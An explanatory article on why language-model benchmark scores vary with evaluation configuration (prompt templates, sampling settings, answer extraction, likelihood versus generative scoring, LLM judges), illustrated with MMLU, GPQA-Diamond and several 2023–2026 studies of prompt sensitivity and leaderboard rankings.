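# Why AI benchmark scores depend on how the test is run

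## How a model's answers become a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the model's responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and governments use them to compare models. A score is usually reported as a single percentage with the names of the model and the benchmark. The percentage also depends on which dated version of the model ran, what text surrounded each question, and how software marked the model's output. All such choices together make up the test's *configuration*. Two evaluators with the same questions and nominally the same model can get different percentages because their configurations differ. The reason is often hard to trace afterwards. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) complain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*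 that most published work documents these details too thinly.

### One question, from dataset to percentage

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. One of its questions is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. There are four options, and the correct one is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4.

A program called the *test harness* gives the model the questions, collects its output and computes the score. It first inserts each question into a *prompt template*, which is the fixed text and layout around the question. A template might have an instruction, then the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". Many templates also put a few solved questions before the one being asked. An MMLU run with five solved questions is called a "5-shot" run.

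Evaluators rarely use the same template. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, found four different templates in four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. It then varied the prompt and the temperature (explained below) for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

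Next the harness sends the prompt to a model. "The model" should mean a *snapshot*, one fixed and dated version, because a product name can refer to different versions over time. Developers keep some snapshots private. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) notes that the MMLU scores in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper came from a private snapshot. The *provider* is the company or server through which the evaluator reaches the model.

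A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Sampling settings* control how the software picks. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked, while top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token and is usually set with a temperature of zero. When the choice is random, a *seed* initializes the random number generator. Two other settings, a token limit and stop sequences, determine when the output ends. Stop sequences are strings that halt generation when they appear.

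The model returns raw text, which might be just "A" or a paragraph about insulin that ends in "so the correct answer is (A)". An *answer extractor* has to find the answer in that text, usually by matching a pattern. A crude pattern that takes the first capital letter from A to D would find an A in any reply that opens with "A muscle cell", whatever answer the reply goes on to give. Mai and Liang had a milder version of this problem when Claude 3 answered in whole sentences where they needed a letter. They added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt, so Claude 3 was tested with a slightly different template from most other models. For open-ended questions, the evaluator may instead use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that extracts the answer and decides whether it is correct.

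The harness then compares the extracted letter with the answer key, gives each answer one mark or zero, and averages the marks. The average depends on how the harness treats replies it can't read. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and ten of its replies are unreadable. If the unreadable replies count as wrong, the score is 70%. If the harness drops them, the score is 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. The rule for whether to include unreadable replies in the total is called the *denominator policy*. The score on MMLU also depends on whether the harness averages over all questions or averages the 57 subject scores, because the subjects differ in size. According to Biderman and colleagues, the two results differ by several percentage points. The official script averages over questions.

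Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole procedure as one nested function:

S_b(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, which contains the questions and their answer key. P is the prompt specification, which turns each question into the text that the model receives. I is inference, which runs the model m on the prompts under given sampling settings, token limits and stop sequences, and returns raw output. E extracts an answer from each output and marks it. In the audit's scheme, E also includes the denominator policy. A aggregates the marks into S_b(m), the score of model m on benchmark b. The original formula puts the subscript b on every letter because each benchmark has its own version of every stage. No term in the formula represents the score of m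 by itself, and changing D, P, I, E or A may change S_b(m) even if the model stays the same.

### What agent tests add

An agent test gives the model a task that takes many steps and more than one call to the model, such as repairing a program. An *agent scaffold* runs the model in a loop, gives it tools (a command line, a file editor, a web browser) and manages how much of the earlier work stays in its context. Some sources also call the scaffold a harness, so it can be confused with the test harness. The tools act on an execution environment, typically an isolated virtual machine or container with its own memory, time limits and network access.

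All of this falls under I in the formula, and it can affect the score more than the rest of I combined. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The environment can even change D. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators, excludes agent tests because scaffolding design, sandbox configuration and other matters need separate treatment.

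A score also depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent's final message says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks the message can score the same run differently from one that checks the database.

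### Letting the model write, or comparing probabilities

The scoring described so far is *generative scoring*, in which the model writes its answer. In *likelihood scoring*, the harness instead computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

In an invented example for the glucose question, the model gives the token "The" a probability of 0.46 after "Answer:", with C at 0.21, A at 0.17, B at 0.05, D at 0.02 and all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.09. Likelihood scoring looks only at the four letters, so it picks C, the most probable of them, and marks the model wrong. Greedy decoding picks "The", and the text may continue, "The glucose enters through GLUT4 transporters, so the answer is A." The extractor finds A and marks the model right. Neither procedure contains a mistake. The results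 differ because likelihood scoring compares the letters' probabilities as the very next token, while the extractor reads the answer the model gives at the end of a written sentence.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six chat-tuned models on MMLU and compared each model's written answer with the most probable letter for its first token. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. For Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, they differed on 15.1% of questions, but accuracy was 52.0% by text and 51.2% by first token, so the two methods can give nearly equal scores even when many of the answers differ. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question on moral scenarios, which earns nothing when the text is scored, but comparing the letters' probabilities still produced an answer each time.

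An option longer than one token needs a little arithmetic. The probability of a string y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, after a prompt x is a product of token probabilities, and harnesses add logarithms instead:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding them up puts long options at a disadvantage. Two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each sum to −1.83, while six tokens with 0.6 each sum to −3.06. The short option wins even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens reverses the order (−0.92 against −0.51). Biderman and colleagues describe two other corrections: dividing by the option's length in bytes, and subtracting the option's log-probability without the question. Each correction can select a different option from the same model output.

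Likelihood scoring also comes in two layouts, which *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze and lettered. In the cloze layout, the harness appends each option's text to the question separately, so the model never sees the options together. In the lettered layout, the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the likelihoods of their letters. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for Mistral-7B under cloze and 72.4% under the lettered layout. The older GPT-NeoX-20B did worse under the lettered layout, scoring 26.6%, about what guessing yields, compared with 38.0% under cloze.

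There are decent reasons for either method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) prefers likelihoods because they require no parsing or random sampling. It also claims they are less sensitive to the order of the options, though only the cloze layout guarantees that. Likelihoods also suit base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may never produce a clear letter. Generated answers are closer to how people use chat models, and they can be scored even when a provider does not release token probabilities, as many commercial providers do not. Mai and Liang gave this lack of probabilities as their reason for moving Stanford's HELM leaderboard to generated letters. Neither method consistently gives higher scores. In the cybersecurity audit, switching methods raised one model's score and lowered another's.

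### Three MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the script written by MMLU's creators (the "Original"), while the leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit lab. Hugging Face ran the Original, the Harness and a third implementation, from HELM, on the same models.

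The three prompts were nearly identical, and all used five solved examples. The original opened with a line naming the subject, then gave the question, the four lettered options and "Answer:". HELM added "Question:" and an extra space. The EleutherAI Harness left out the subject line and put "Question:" before the question and "Choices:" before the options.

Three implementations of MMLU read a model's answer differently. The original implementation compared the probabilities of the four answer letters and ignored all other tokens. HELM took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and checked whether it was the correct letter. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that ranks the correct letter first among the four but would have written "Zygote". That answer counts as correct under the original implementation but wrong under HELM. The EleutherAI Harness scored each complete answer,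 including both the letter and the text, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens.

| MMLU score (%) | Original | HELM | EleutherAI Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original and HELM scores are nearly the same, so the "Zygote" problem cannot have been common in these models once they had five examples to copy. Scoring the full answers lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by seven.

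The prompt and the method of reading answers both changed here, so the table alone doesn't show which was responsible. Biderman and colleagues later kept the prompt fixed, without solved examples, and compared scoring the answer letters with scoring the option texts. When the option texts replaced the letters, Mistral-7B fell from 58.6% to 48.3% and Falcon-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%. Changing only the reading method produced the same pattern, so the small differences in prompt wording are unlikely to be the main cause. A tokenization fault in the version of the Harness then in use may also explain part of the leaderboard's shortfall. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported the fault and estimated that it lowered LLaMA models' scores by around five points. EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their MMLU code to match Original, and Hugging Face began rerunning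 every model.

### What a changed score can mean

A score may change with the configuration because the model gives different answers. A new prompt template, temperature or model snapshot changes the text the model produces, including some of its answers. Google announced that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU using a method in which the model reasons in writing before answering. With the standard five-example prompt, it scored 83.7%. Mai and Liang object that Google compared the higher score with a GPT-4 score from the standard method.

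A score can also change because the same answer received a different mark, after a change to the extractor, the scoring rule or the denominator policy. Berriche and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the model's answers by checking whether an evaluator can apply the new rule to stored outputs. If so, the rule accounts for the entire difference in score. If the change requires new outputs, the difference also includes chance variation between runs.

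*The task itself may also have changed*. A web browser turns a test of recall into a test of search, and the cloze layout prevents the model from comparing the options. The old and new scores then measure different abilities, so it makes little sense to ask which is correct. The comparison between likelihood and generative scoring fits none of these descriptions neatly, because likelihood scoring leaves no written answer to mark again. Berriche and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of comparison.

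If a stricter extractor lowered every model's score by five points, their ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when a method affects some models more than others. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under Original but trailed it by 3.9 under the EleutherAI Harness, because the full-answer method lowered LLaMA-65B's score much more. When models' scores are close, much smaller shifts can change the ranking. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, reports that changing details such as the order of the options or the method of selecting the answer moved models by up to eight places on popular multiple-choice benchmarks.

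## Twelve prompt templates marked in two ways

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) made prompt templates well known as a cause of unstable scores. The team kept the wording of each prompt and changed only its layout: the separators between its parts, the spacing, the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", and the numbering style of the options. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two layouts of the same task. Across more than 50 tasks and several models, the average difference was about ten points.

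In one of the tasks, the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% when the labels in the prompt were "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% when the same labels had no colons. Random guessing would get 25%, so a score of 4.3% probably means the colons pushed the model towards one rare category, whatever the passage was about.

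### How the search over layouts works

Sclar and colleagues generate layouts from a small grammar. Its basic unit is a field, which has a label, a separator and a slot for text, as in "Passage: TEXT". Joining two fields gives a layout such as "Passage: TEXT || Answer: TEXT". Equivalent layouts have the same fields with the same labels, so they can differ in separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering but not in wording. The instruction changes only to match the numbering, for example when the options it mentions go from A and B to I and II. The solved examples and their order stay fixed.

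The search estimates the *spread*, which is the accuracy of the best layout minus the accuracy of the worst. Measuring it directly is expensive, since 320 layouts on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls. The search program, FormatSpread, treats the layouts like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. For each layout it keeps a probability distribution over the layout's true accuracy. After S right answers out of N, this is a Beta(α + S, β + N − S) distribution, where α and β encode a starting guess based on the task's original layout. Each round has three steps:

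1. Draw a random accuracy from every layout's distribution.
2. Take the layout with the highest draw and run it on a small batch of new questions.
3. Update that layout's distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.

This method is known as Thompson sampling. A layout with 14 right answers out of 20 has the same average as one with 140 out of 200, but its draws vary more, so the search still tries it occasionally until its accuracy is clearer. After using half its model calls, the search starts choosing the lowest draw to find the worst layout, and keeps the counts it already has. With 320 layouts and 51,200 model calls, it estimated the spread to within one point, compared with within four points when the calls were divided evenly among the layouts.

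The main results use likelihood scoring restricted to the valid options. Sclar and colleagues also tried generative scoring, which counted an output as correct only if it began with the right answer. The median spread was then 12 to 28 points depending on the model, compared with 7.5 under likelihood scoring. Part of the increase may come from layouts that led the model to write something matching none of the options.

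The scoring method may change which layout scores higher. In the stereotype task, the layout with colons scored 61.2% under the generative rule and the layout without them scored 33.2%, the reverse of the likelihood result. The tables don't show which model produced either pair of figures, so this reversal is only suggestive.

### The same templates under a judge

A prefix rule and likelihood scoring both depend on the answer appearing in a particular place, but a chat model may put it elsewhere. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers had attributed to the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they compared strict scoring methods with an LLM judge.

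They tested seven chat-tuned models. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC), OpenbookQA (elementary science questions) and GPQA-Diamond. The other three need a written answer: NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). All runs used greedy decoding.

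GPT-4o produced twelve templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The multiple-choice benchmarks share one set. One template in that set ends in "Response:", another specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]", and four number the options from 1 to 4 instead of using letters. These templates vary more than Sclar and colleagues' layouts did, because the wording of the instruction changes too.

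The strict method depended on the benchmark. For multiple choice, it compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the options. For NarrativeQA, it measured word overlap with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half a mark when the reference is "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the answer key. SimpleQA had no strict method. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

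Hua and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy varied across the twelve templates, using the standard deviation. They also measured whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. With four models, ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0.8 if two adjacent models swap places, and −1 if the order reverses. The reported figure is the average of ρ over all 66 pairs of templates.

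On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28 (28 points). When the judge marked the answers, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.005 (half a point), so accuracy with each of the twelve templates must have been within two points of the mean. Gemma-2 therefore wrote the right answer about nine times in ten even with the template that brought it down to the level of guessing under likelihood scoring.

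Rankings also became more stable. Switching from lettered to numbered options had completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. The average correlation between two templates' rankings of those models was 0.30 under likelihood scoring and 0.92 under the judge. An average of 0.92 would result if six in ten pairs of templates ranked the models identically and the other four differed only in the order of two adjacent models.

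| Average rank correlation between templates | Strict method | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not run |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | none | none | 0.81 |

The strict method covered only the four open models on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so its figures are comparable with the second column of results but not the third. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation mainly because they outperform the open models, not because of how answers are scored. On ARC-Challenge, for example, all three average above 93% and the open models between 82% and 91%, so the two groups rarely mix in the rankings. For the four open models on GPQA-Diamond, the correlation under the judge is only 0.50, and the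 choice of template still often changes their order.

### Does the judge remove the sensitivity or measure something else?

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the strict method was likelihood scoring, which did not use the written answers that the judge marked.

Some of the templates are poorly suited to likelihood scoring. Five of the twelve prescribe the wording of the reply, and a model that follows the instruction to write "I have chosen option B" will start with "I". If the harness compares the letters' probabilities at that point, it does so before the model has reached its answer. Hua and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the letters or the full text of the options, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. Running an ordinary answer extractor on the written replies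 that the judge read would have tested strict marking more directly.

NarrativeQA and MATH do allow a comparison of two ways of marking written answers. On NarrativeQA, the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, which fits the idea that word overlap penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. On MATH, the judge made almost no difference (0.959 against 0.965), and accuracy varied little under either method. The MATH program simplifies expressions before comparing them, so two ways of writing the same quantity can both be marked correct. A well-designed marking rule can therefore be as stable as a judge. The MATH templates were also a mild test, because they put short headings such as "Problem:" and "Solution:" around the question, and some differed only in their solved examples.

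The paper's results for two older models support the explanation based on likelihoods. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0 and the mean hardly changed. In Wang and colleagues' MMLU test, Llama's most probable letter also disagreed with its written answer more often than Mistral's did.

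It is less clear how far this explains the 76-point difference. Most of Sclar and colleagues' models were base models, which had no training in following instructions, and nobody has scored their outputs with a judge. For Falcon-7B, a layout's accuracy correlated above 0.93 with the share of outputs that matched any valid option. A judge could credit a correct answer phrased as "I think the answer is B", which fails a prefix rule, but it could not credit an output that contains no answer.

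The score also depends on the judge's prompt and model snapshot, and a later version of the judge may mark differently. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge marking with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Mean accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been marking its own answers. Its standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged itself and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged it, so most of its apparent sensitivity to templates came from the judge. ARC-Challenge is easy to mark because the judge only has to match a reply to one of four options. Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can change scores considerably on benchmarks such as SimpleQA.

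### Stable averages and changing answers

Three students checked the judge. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Gemma-2 supplied the multiple-choice answers and GPT-4.1-mini the rest. Overall, the students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On NarrativeQA, kappa was only 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.69 on a similar measure.

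The check also showed that 73% of questions across the six benchmarks got the same verdict under all twelve templates. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That seems too strong, because the verdict changed with the template on the other 27% of questions, and on almost half of those in GPQA-Diamond. The stable questions also include any that the model got wrong every time.

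Averages can hide such changes. Suppose that one template leads a model to answer questions 1 to 50 correctly and another leads it to answer questions 51 to 100 correctly. Both templates score 50%, even though the result on every question depends on the template. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures this effect with an "interaction fraction":

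interaction fraction = 1 − (global span / local span)

The global span is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores on a dataset. The local span is the difference between each question's best and worst scores under any template, averaged over the questions. In the invented example, the global span is 0 and the local span is 1, so the interaction fraction is 100%. Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets not used in training. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst templates' averages missed more than half of the variation on individual questions.

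Sadrieh's results also complicate the case against likelihood scoring. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with likelihoods than with generated text, the opposite of what Hua and colleagues found. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity to the template, because the right option can stay slightly more probable than the others even when the text the model would write changes. Sadrieh scored generated answers by their overlap with the reference text, so correct answers in unexpected words could have caused the variation. But Sadrieh inspected outputs by hand and found that the models consistently answered in the expected form. On a two-option dataset, they always wrote one of the two options and sometimes switched between them when the template changed, which a judge would also have detected.

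The two findings are compatible if likelihood scoring depends on how well the prompt prepares the model to give an option next. Sadrieh's fine-tuning taught the models to answer directly, while some of Hua and colleagues' templates called for an introductory phrase. If so, likelihood scoring may overstate sensitivity for an ordinary chat model and understate it for a model trained to answer in the expected form. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

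Other evidence points to some sensitivity in the models themselves. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, presented at ICML 2026, measures how small changes to a prompt alter the interactions between parts of the input. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in models that were larger, fine-tuned or dense (using all their parameters for every token), and when the prompt included solved examples. These reductions are consistent with the earlier finding by Sclar and colleagues that larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

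### A newer model on GPQA-Diamond

The largest of Hua and colleagues' open models has nine billion parameters, and their commercial models date from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss extends the evidence to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The four GPQA-Diamond templates that Epoch compared differ in what they request, and the libraries they come from have different default temperatures:

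| Library | What the template requests | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness (EleutherAI) | Step-by-step thinking, with no set form for the answer | 0 for models reached through an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A final answer of A, B, C or D | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

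Some of the libraries also add a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question. The openbench message is "You are a helpful assistant." In simple-evals, the message depends on the model, and reasoning models get none.

Epoch measured scores from 74% to 80% with different prompts and temperatures, a range that sampling error alone could produce. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A single pair of runs would need to differ by about eight points to reach conventional significance, so the test cannot rule out a real effect of a few points. Epoch also varied the temperature along with the prompt, which makes it hard to attribute a small difference to either.

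Epoch thinks prompts typically matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond, though they mattered more for earlier models and can still have a large effect in agent tests. Epoch also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs, which would be unlikely if the choice among ordinary templates still changed scores by tens of points.

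### Whether the best template for one model suits another

The best templates for one model are often not the best for another, so evaluators can't assume that a template chosen on one model will suit the rest. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested 30 templates on four text-classification datasets, listed the ten best for each of 19 base models, and compared the lists for every pair of models. It measured overlap as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of ten would typically share three or four templates, for an overlap of about 0.2, while an overlap above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates. Only a few pairs of models exceeded 0.5, and even models from the same family often had different best templates.

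Sclar and colleagues found that when one layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Layout could also change which model scored higher. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% probability that the other model would lead by at least two points under another layout.

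Both findings come from likelihood scoring, so they may partly reflect how well each template suited that method. When Voronov and colleagues kept the model and the solved examples fixed but calculated the label probabilities differently, the best templates also changed. The average overlap between the lists of best templates ranged from 0.23 to 0.54.

Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July 2026, provides evidence from generated text. The best template for Llama3.2-1B was also the best for Qwen3-0.6B on about 30% of datasets, and the worst templates matched on about 43%. The datasets had 6.3 templates on average, so random choices would match on roughly one in six datasets. The two models' results therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but not enough to make one model's best template a safe choice for the other. Sadrieh fine-tuned both models, which are very small, and made the comparison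 to choose templates for training, so the percentages may not carry over to large chat models.

How much this matters depends on how much scores differ between templates. When the judge marked the answers, Gemma-2's twelve ARC-Challenge scores were so close that choosing its best template would have raised its score by less than two points. For Sadrieh's Llama3.2-1B models, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged 57% of the mean score, and a template chosen to suit another model could lower their scores by far more than two points.

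## Twelve models under 26 test setups

Anyone who runs a multiple-choice benchmark has to choose an order for the options, a prompt template and a scoring method. Alzahrani and colleagues tested how these choices affect a leaderboard. They ranked 11 open models on MMLU by comparing the likelihoods each model assigned to the four answer letters, then repeated the test, changing one thing at a time.

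Some of the changes reordered the models drastically. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 41.8% to 66.4% when the correct answer was always option A, moving it from last place to first, and fell to 23.4% when the correct answer was always D. The model tends to pick the first option, so its score depends heavily on how often that option is right. Shuffling the options moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth, although that test covered only three of the 57 subjects. The team had checked those three by hand for options such as "Both A and B", which stop making sense in a new order. Small wording changes, such as removing the line naming the subject or replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

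*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) uses only configurations from published evaluations, which rules out setups no evaluator would choose, such as putting every correct answer at A. It also records the mark for every question under each configuration, so a change in rank can be traced to the questions that caused it.

### The grid

The 12 models are instruction-tuned, have 3 to 70 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They all answered the same 3,679 questions: 1,000 each from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene), and 679 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Every question has four options.

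In 24 of the configurations, which combine four prompt templates with six option orders (the original and five fixed shuffles), the model writes its answer. It can write at most eight tokens. Pattern matching is used to find a letter or digit in the reply, and an unreadable reply counts as wrong. The other two configurations use likelihood scoring in the cloze layout, where the order of the options can't matter, and divide each option's log-probability by its number of tokens. All runs use greedy decoding and no solved examples.

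Parupudi's reference setup uses letter labels, the original option order and written answers. Testing 12 models on 3,679 questions under 26 setups gives about 1.15 million graded answers.

### Robust, reference and optimistic accuracy

Let cᵢₖ be 1 if a model answers question i correctly under configuration k, and 0 otherwise. With n questions, and r for the reference configuration, Parupudi computes three accuracies for each model:

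robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ cᵢₖ

reference accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢᵣ

optimistic accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ cᵢₖ

Robust accuracy counts the questions that the model gets right under every configuration, and optimistic accuracy counts those it gets right under at least one. In this invented grid, two models answer four questions under three configurations, and K1 is the reference:

| | Model X: K1 | K2 | K3 | Model Y: K1 | K2 | K3 |
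|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Model X has a robust accuracy of 25%, a reference accuracy of 50% and an optimistic accuracy of 75%. It scores 50% under every setup, even though its marks on questions 2 and 3 change. The gap between robust and optimistic accuracy can therefore be much wider than the range of scores across setups.

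Both ends of the band also depend on the number of configurations, because adding one can only lower robust accuracy and raise optimistic accuracy. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) measures robust accuracy across option orders alone, calls it worst-case accuracy, and notes that testing a sample of the orders can only overstate it. If a model had a 95% chance of answering any question correctly under each of the 26 configurations, independently, its robust accuracy would be 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. Real results are not independent across configurations, so this is only a rough guide to how fast robust accuracy falls.

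Optimistic accuracy has a worse problem, because a program that always replied "A" would score 100%. Each of the four options comes first in at least one of Parupudi's six orders, so the program would get every question right under some configuration.

### How far the scores moved

| Accuracy (%) | Reference | Lowest | Highest | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 | 3.7 |
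| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | 19.6 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 | 21.5 |
| qwen3-32b | 79.9 | 38.0 | 80.2 | 4.8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 12.2 |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7 | 39.5 | 60.8 | 10.0 |

The top model on the reference leaderboard, gemma4-31b, also had the widest range, from 31% to 89%. Its optimistic accuracy was about 98%. Two models that rank near the bottom, mixtral-8x7b and llama3.1-8b, had the narrowest ranges, about 19 points each. On average, 85% of a model's correct answers under the reference configuration became wrong under at least one other.

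Under the reference configuration, ten of the 12 models scored within about 1.5 points of their best, so most of the range comes from configurations that lowered their scores. Parupudi describes a leaderboard score as one point drawn from a wide band, but for most models the reference score is near the top of that band.

To compare the three choices, Parupudi varied one at a time, kept the others at the reference, and counted the questions each model answered correctly under every setting. On average, models did so for 60% of all questions when the option order varied, 40% when the template varied and 31% when the scoring method varied. The scoring method had the largest effect even though it had the fewest settings, with three (the reference and the two likelihood configurations) compared with six for option order.

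### Four possible winners

Parupudi also lists every model that ranks first under at least one configuration, a set of possible winners. It has four members.

| Template | Last words of the prompt | Winner | Winner's score | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods | "Answer with the letter only:" | gemma4-31b under all six orders | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | "The correct option is" | gemma4-31b under all six | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
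| Longer instruction, letters | "Your choice:" | gemma4-31b under four, qwen3-14b under two | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Digits | "Answer (1-4):" | qwen3-14b under all six | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
| Likelihood, plain question | "Answer:" | llama3.3-70b | 61.0% | 1 |
| Likelihood, with "Question:" | "Answer:" | mixtral-8x7b | 60.5% | 3 |

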